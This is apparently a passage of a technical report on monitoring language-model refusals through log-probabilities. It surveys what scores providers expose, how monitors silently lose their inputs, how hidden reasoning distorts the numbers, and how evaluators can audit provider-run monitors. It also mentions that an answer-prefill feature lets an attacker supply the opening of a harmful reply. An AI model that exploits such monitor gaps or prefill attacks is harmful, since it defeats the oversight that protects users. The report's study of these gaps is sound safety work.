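At 50 tokens per second, sending log-probabilities for the full vocabulary would take about 205 megabits per second for a single user. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this bandwidth is likely the main reason most providers don't return full distributions. Log-probabilities for 103 chosen tokens need less than three times as much data as a top-20 list, so bandwidth is not a reason to withhold them. The argument for sending only the margin is that it keeps individual token scores secret, since it releases just one number per step.

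Some of the software for this already exists. SGLang and vLLM both support logits processors, small programs that receive the logits at every step and can change them before the model picks a token. Developers use them mainly to restrict what a model can write, but a processor could also read the lexicon's scores and calculate the margin. NVIDIA's *dynamo.logits_processing* defines a common interface for processors that covers SGLang, vLLM and NVIDIA's own TensorRT-LLM. One of its examples forces the model to write a fixed series of tokens and then end the reply. The stop rule would need the same mechanism to replace an answer with a standard refusal, and the operator would have to hold back the first five tokens.

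The SGLang connection in NVIDIA's Dynamo, a system for running models on servers, was not ready for production use. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* describes a test version that can only make the model write "Hello world!". SGLang passes the processor the logits for a whole batch of requests, but not the text written so far or the position in the reply. The logits are enough to compute the margin at a single step, but the stop rule requires a separate count to five for each reply. The test version keeps such a count but never deletes the records of finished replies, so its memory use grows. A monitor would also need a way to send its scores back to the user, because a processor normally outputs only a changed set of logits.

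An outside customer who receives only the margin has to trust that the server uses the agreed lexicon with the right token IDs for that model, picks the ten highest scores on each side, and reads them before temperature and penalties are applied. A mistake in any of these steps would still produce a plausible number. The customer also couldn't try a different lexicon later, which might be necessary because the English phrase list worked much worse on Qwen than on Llama.

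With the 103 values, the customer could recalculate the margin and check for some errors. The probabilities of the different tokens must add up to no more than 1. If the interface also returns a top-20 list from the same distribution, a lexicon token on that list must have the same value in both places, and one not on it can't be more likely than the 20th token. A false margin would rarely contradict the top-20 list, because the list usually isn't enough to calculate the margin.

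Neither form shows which model produced the scores. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that customers have no practical way to verify that a provider is still serving the same model. Providers change their software and hardware, modify models in response to new jailbreaks, and may quietly switch to a compressed version. Such a change could shift the margins enough to make a fixed threshold unreliable. Finlayson and colleagues' method could identify a model from its full distributions, but customers cannot use it if the provider hides those distributions to protect the model.

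Keeping the full distribution secret also gives limited protection, because even a short list of log-probabilities reveals more than the likely next words. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues determined the number format of a model's logits from a single call, by looking for a constant that could be added to all 20 log-probabilities to give numbers the format can represent. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and GPT-4o used a 16-bit format. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits can reveal attributes of the input that the user's question was not about. Classifiers trained on as few as 100 examples predicted these attributes with better than chance accuracy.

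As a compromise, the provider could return only the margin but store the 103 values and let an auditor inspect a random sample. For a million replies of 64 tokens, the stored values would take up about 26 gigabytes, compared with about 33 terabytes for full distributions. The auditor could recalculate the margins and test other lexicons without customers seeing the values. To confirm that the stored values came from the model that wrote the replies, the auditor would also need to run that model on some of the same prompts.

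## What providers give customers and outside evaluators

Most operators use a model through a company's interface, so that company decides which scores they see. The strongest commercial models of late 2026 often return none. OpenAI returns log-probabilities only when a model answers without reasoning first, so customers get none from GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons first. Google and xAI have removed them from their newest models, but DeepSeek returns them even for the model's reasoning. An outside evaluator who needs more than customers get has to arrange access with the developer.

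### What the interfaces return

The table below uses OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and *Create chat completion* for OpenAI's models. The entries for xAI, DeepSeek and DeepInfra, which hosts open-weight models, come from xAI's *Chat Completions*, DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* and DeepInfra's documentation. The entry for Claude relies on an older Anthropic page about using Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. The evidence on Google's current models is a reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

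| Provider | Log-probabilities | Longest list | Current models excluded | Reasoning tokens | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only with reasoning turned off | 20 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol; GPT-6.2 Astra not confirmed | Not covered | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Request ignored | None | All Claude models in 2025; not confirmed since | Not covered | September 2025 |
| Google | Not for Gemini 3 models | 20 in 2025 | All Gemini 3 models | Not confirmed | 2025 and 2026 |
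| xAI | Older models only | 8 | Grok 4.20 and newer | Not covered | October 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 20 | None listed | Covered | November 2026 |
| DeepInfra | Yes | 20 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | November 2026 |
| Mistral | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | – |

OpenAI's reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. At any level other than "none", OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" level. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but Terra defaults to medium, so a program has to turn its reasoning off to get log-probabilities. A model may refuse more or less often when it reasons first, so a refusal rate measured in one mode is weak evidence about the other.

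OpenAI has raised the maximum length of its list of most likely tokens from five, the limit in its 2023 tutorial, to 20. The API sometimes returns fewer tokens than requested, so a monitor should count the tokens it received before calculating how likely a token missing from the list could be.

Log-probabilities cover only text that the user can read. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, which describes the newer of the company's two interfaces, includes them with ordinary text output. A customer can request the reasoning tokens too, but only in encrypted form, for a program to send back with the next message. A refusal can arrive as a separate kind of output that contains an explanation but has no field for log-probabilities. The operator would then know that the model had refused, but not how close it had come to answering.

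xAI's older models return at most eight tokens per position. A token missing from a list of eight can have a probability of up to 11%, compared with 4.8% for a list of 20. The interface returns the model's reasoning as text, but the log-probabilities cover only the final message.

DeepSeek has widened access to log-probabilities. An older guide to its reasoning model, reproduced in Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, listed them as unsupported. The current interface returns two sets of log-probability lists, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, reasoning is on by default and customers can read it. The separate lists would help a monitor such as Park and colleagues' stop rule, which must start counting at the first token of the visible answer.

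DeepSeek also has a test feature that lets customers write the opening of the model's answer and have the model continue from there. They can then read the next-token distribution after words the model did not choose. If a monitor's "unsafe" verdict consists of two tokens, for example, a customer could supply "un" and read the probability that "safe" comes next. An attacker could use the same feature to supply the opening of a harmful reply.

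Google's interface has changed the most. Log-probabilities became generally available on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers, on June 9, 2025, according to rodrigomalara in *Vertex AI Gemini logprobs support*. A month later, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented the feature as a way to see why a model had chosen one word over another. Requests for log-probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro later began to fail. One developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had a classifier that used them and worked until the day the requests failed.

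The person who replied to J_Kvt called the change "WAI" ("working as intended") and said that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities. The thread does not show whether this person works for Google. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a developer in the other thread reported that version 2.5 had stopped returning them too.

Developers had already complained about unstable access. *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* describes a developer's attempts over almost a year to use log-probabilities, which worked at some times on one of Google's two interfaces, at other times on both, and then on neither. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that a newer Google interface left out the settings for log-probabilities. An operator who builds a monitor on a commercial top-k list therefore needs a second method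 in case the list becomes unavailable.

### How a monitor can miss the loss of its scores

Google's interface returned an error that explained the problem, which is the easiest case to handle. xAI's newer models silently ignore a request for log-probabilities and send a normal reply. Anthropic's page from 2025 also lists the request as ignored. A program that raises an alarm only when a probability exceeds a threshold will then never raise one, because it receives no probabilities.

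OpenAI's interface has sometimes returned an error when asked for log-probabilities and sometimes left them out of an otherwise normal reply. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer tested four models from the GPT-5 series with several combinations of settings. GPT-5.1 returned lists of up to five tokens. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one token but gave a server error when asked for two or more. With one setting missing, all four sent a normal reply without log-probabilities. Another developer later got 20 tokens from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but the results show why a monitor should check that it has received a full list at every step and treat a missing one as a failure.

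DeepSeek's interface reports a placeholder log-probability of −9999.0 for any generated token that is not among the 20 most likely. The real value is usually far higher. In a 500-token reply, one such token lowers the average log-probability by about 20, which would make the average useless as a measure of the model's confidence. With the tail mass of 0.005 from the earlier example, ordinary sampling would pick about 2.5 such tokens per 500.

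A program can avoid this by replacing −9999.0 with the log-probability of the 20th most likely token, which is the highest value the written token could have. The placeholder doesn't distort a sum of probabilities, because *e* to the power of −9999 is effectively zero. Under greedy decoding, the placeholder can't appear.

### What hidden reasoning does to the numbers

Log-probabilities for the visible answer would tell a monitor less about a reasoning model than about one that answers immediately. By the time the answer begins, the model may already have decided in its reasoning whether to refuse. The first visible token then reflects that one line of reasoning. If $r$ stands for a possible line of reasoning, the overall chance of a refusal is

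$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{refusal} \mid r)$$

Suppose that 60% of the time a model reasons to a refusal and 40% of the time to compliance, and that it then follows its conclusion with 99.9% probability. The overall chance of a refusal is about 60%, but a user who reads the probabilities at the start of one answer will see a refusal probability of either 99.9% or 0.1%. The user can't tell from either number that the next attempt could easily end differently.

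A full set of logits at the first visible token would not help with this, because those logits depend on the same line of reasoning. The user would have to sample the reasoning several times or read the token probabilities within it. DeepSeek's probability lists for reasoning tokens make it possible in principle to read them, but a decision may emerge gradually over hundreds of tokens, and a fixed set of words is unlikely to identify it.

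OpenAI's restriction is a bigger loss for monitors that follow the answer as the model writes it than for detectors that predict a refusal from the first token. First-token detectors would be much less useful on a reasoning model anyway, but following the whole answer is still useful because a reply can turn harmful after a harmless opening.

### Estimating probabilities from text alone

A customer without scores can send the same request many times and count the refusals. With 100 replies and a true refusal rate of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of five percentage points, so it will usually fall between 40% and 60%. An advantage of this method for reasoning models is that every reply includes fresh reasoning, so repeated sampling measures the overall refusal rate directly.

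Repeated sampling is expensive, however. Newer OpenAI models do not support the setting for requesting several replies at once, so 100 replies take 100 requests. Each reply also needs its own reasoning. In an example from xAI's documentation, a model uses 94 reasoning tokens before answering "What is 101*3?" in nine visible tokens. Sampling just the first word of that answer 100 times would take 9,400 reasoning tokens. A decoding-time monitor would have to repeat this at every step it checked, so the method is practical only for tests.

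The customer also can't choose how the model samples. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and DeepSeek's reasoning mode ignores it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model also uses top-p sampling at 0.95 when it reasons with tools. If a refusal word has a probability of 3% but falls outside the most likely tokens that make up the 95%, the model will never write it at that step, however many times the customer repeats the request.

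The refusal count still correctly measures what users will get, because their replies come from the same restricted sampling. But it is a poor measure of how close the model came to refusing. A small change to the prompt could move the refusal word into the group of words that can be sampled, and suddenly make refusals appear.

For live monitoring, an operator can instead have a second model judge partial replies from GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Luna could do this with reasoning off, a setting in which it returns log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. An open-weight model on DeepInfra could also do it. One of DeepInfra's interfaces sends each token's log-probability as the model writes it, so a program wouldn't have to wait for the end of the reply. In both cases, the scores describe the second model's judgement and contain no information about the other tokens Astra might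 have written.

### Monitoring inside the provider's systems

The provider's servers compute every logit, so none of these limits apply to the provider. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers that check for cyber and biological misuse while the model writes its reply. They can block the reply, and for some requests the system pauses mid-reply for several seconds while they review the text. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a monitor for misaligned behaviour by the model itself, which runs asynchronously and triggers alerts when necessary.

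OpenAI does not specify whether the misuse classifiers read text, logits or hidden states, so outsiders can't tell how much the company gains from its fuller access. Guan and colleagues found that good text classifiers did about as well as probes, which suggests that a provider might reasonably use text alone and keep hidden states for checks that need to use less compute.

Some providers share the results of their own checks. OpenAI's customers can request moderation results for both the prompt and the reply. DeepSeek has an optional safety check that reviews the model's input and output and counts the tokens used for the review as part of the reply. These services save customers the work of building a monitor, but they apply the provider's idea of harm. A hospital or school that needs a different threshold, or is worried about a different kind of reply, still has to build its own monitor.

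The arrangement also gives the provider, which has the most to lose from a bad result, control over the best evidence of one. A provider can test a refusal lexicon against full logits, find that a new model comes close to complying with many harmful requests, and still release it because the text output contains only clean refusals. Customers would see the same refusals and could not discover how close the model came to complying.

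### The case for and against releasing log-probabilities

The main commercial argument for withholding log-probabilities is that they help competitors copy a model. Text gives a student model one token to imitate at each position, while a top-20 list gives it 20 tokens and their probabilities. In the five-token example, the text might show only "Here", while a single top-2 list would also give the exact probability of "I", 24%. Estimating that probability from text alone would leave an uncertainty of about eight percentage points either way, even with 100 samples.

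Neither OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 nor xAI's reference gives a reason for the restrictions. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, one customer guesses that OpenAI wants to stop people from "stealing" its models. The security research on last layers, hidden prompts and number formats suggests a second possible reason. DeepSeek probably has less to protect, since it has published the weights of earlier models such as R1, and anyone with the weights can compute every score.

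Withholding the scores makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. In 2023, researchers at Stanford trained a model called Alpaca on only the text of 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Short lists are also imperfect training data. Shen and colleagues trained a student model on lists of 32 tokens per position, and it called tools far too often because the lists left out the token that mattered.

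Withholding log-probabilities also hurts customers who use them outside research. OpenAI's 2023 tutorial recommended log-probabilities for sorting text into categories, with a confidence threshold and manual review for uncertain cases. A company that screens messages this way can't easily apply a threshold if it receives only the label "harmful". Customers also lose one of the few ways to notice that a provider has changed a model without announcing it.

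The argument about copying is strongest for long lists of log-probabilities on unlimited prompts. It is weak for a small, fixed set of tokens, because a competitor would learn little about writing good code or prose from the scores of "Sorry", "illegal" and a hundred similar tokens. The value of full distributions therefore doesn't justify refusing all log-probabilities. The risk to hidden prompts is harder to dismiss, because nobody has measured how much of a prompt an attacker could recover from the scores of a refusal lexicon alone.

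A limit on the number of requests could reduce the risk further. An error message in *Get logprobs at output token level* shows that Google once had a daily limit, but a developer reached it after three calls, which is too few for any serious test. If a provider allowed 1,000 requests a day, an evaluator could run an experiment the size of Park and colleagues', with 720 attacks, in one day, while a competitor who wanted a million replies would need almost three years. The competitor could open many accounts, so the limit would work only if the provider checked who its customers were.

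### What evaluators have asked for

Researchers had asked for this kind of exception before the recent restrictions. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined what outside researchers need and proposed research interfaces that would include access to output logits and the ability to fine-tune a model. Approved researchers would get more access than ordinary customers, while the weights would stay with the developer.

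Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors with access to weights, activations and gradients can find stronger attacks and examine how a model works, and that auditors also need information about training and deployment. On this view, log-probabilities are a useful but modest improvement on text alone. They also want auditors to state what access they had, because a clean result means much less if the auditor could only send prompts and read replies.

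Jones and colleagues' forecasts for Claude models, described earlier, needed log-probabilities for sentences that the researchers had written. An outside evaluator could not get these from Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface, which returned no log-probabilities in September 2025. OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek document log-probabilities only for tokens that the model generates. DeepSeek lets users supply the opening of an answer, so a researcher could work through such a sentence one token at a time, but the calculation would fail at the first token that was not among the 20 most likely.

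The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code for meeting the EU's AI law, commits developers of the most capable models to use independent external evaluators in many cases. The developer and the evaluator still have to agree on what the evaluator can see. The three access levels that Charnock and colleagues use are too coarse for testing a logit monitor. The contract should specify which tokens the evaluator gets scores for or how long the top-k list is, state whether the scores are taken before or after temperature scaling, and cover the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

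### Options between a public interface and the weights

Vetted remote access is the simplest option for a lexicon monitor. For an experiment with 720 replies of 64 tokens, log-probabilities for 103 chosen tokens at each step would take up about 19 megabytes, and full logits about 24 gigabytes. The full logits would let the evaluator test words not chosen in advance, but they would also give a thief far more information about the model.

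A secure facility allows the second kind of research with less risk. Casper and colleagues discuss such physical safeguards, along with technical and legal ones. The evaluator would work on the developer's premises with full logits or even hidden states, and take away only summary figures such as an AUC. This suits testing before release but not a customer who wants to monitor live traffic, and it makes the result harder for other researchers to check.

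Evaluators could also run their own code on the developer's servers, for example as a logits processor. The evaluator would choose the lexicon and the formula, and the developer would inspect the code and the output to check that neither revealed more than the two sides had agreed. This would give the evaluator more freedom than a fixed list of tokens, but the developer would have to inspect the code again after each change.

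In the most restrictive option, the provider runs the monitor itself and reports the scores. An evaluator can test whether the scores are useful without trusting the provider's accuracy figures. The evaluator sends a mix of attacks and harmless requests in the same format, without revealing which are which, and the provider returns each reply with a score. The evaluator then labels the replies and calculates the AUC.

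A high AUC would show that the scores separate harmful replies from safe ones, but not that they came from the model's logits, because the provider could have reported a good text classifier's output as the margin. As a partial check, the evaluator could ask the provider to run the same code on an open-weight model, then compare the results with its own calculation. Matching results would show that the code computes the margin correctly, but the evaluator would still need some access to the closed model's scores to confirm that the provider had run the code on that model.
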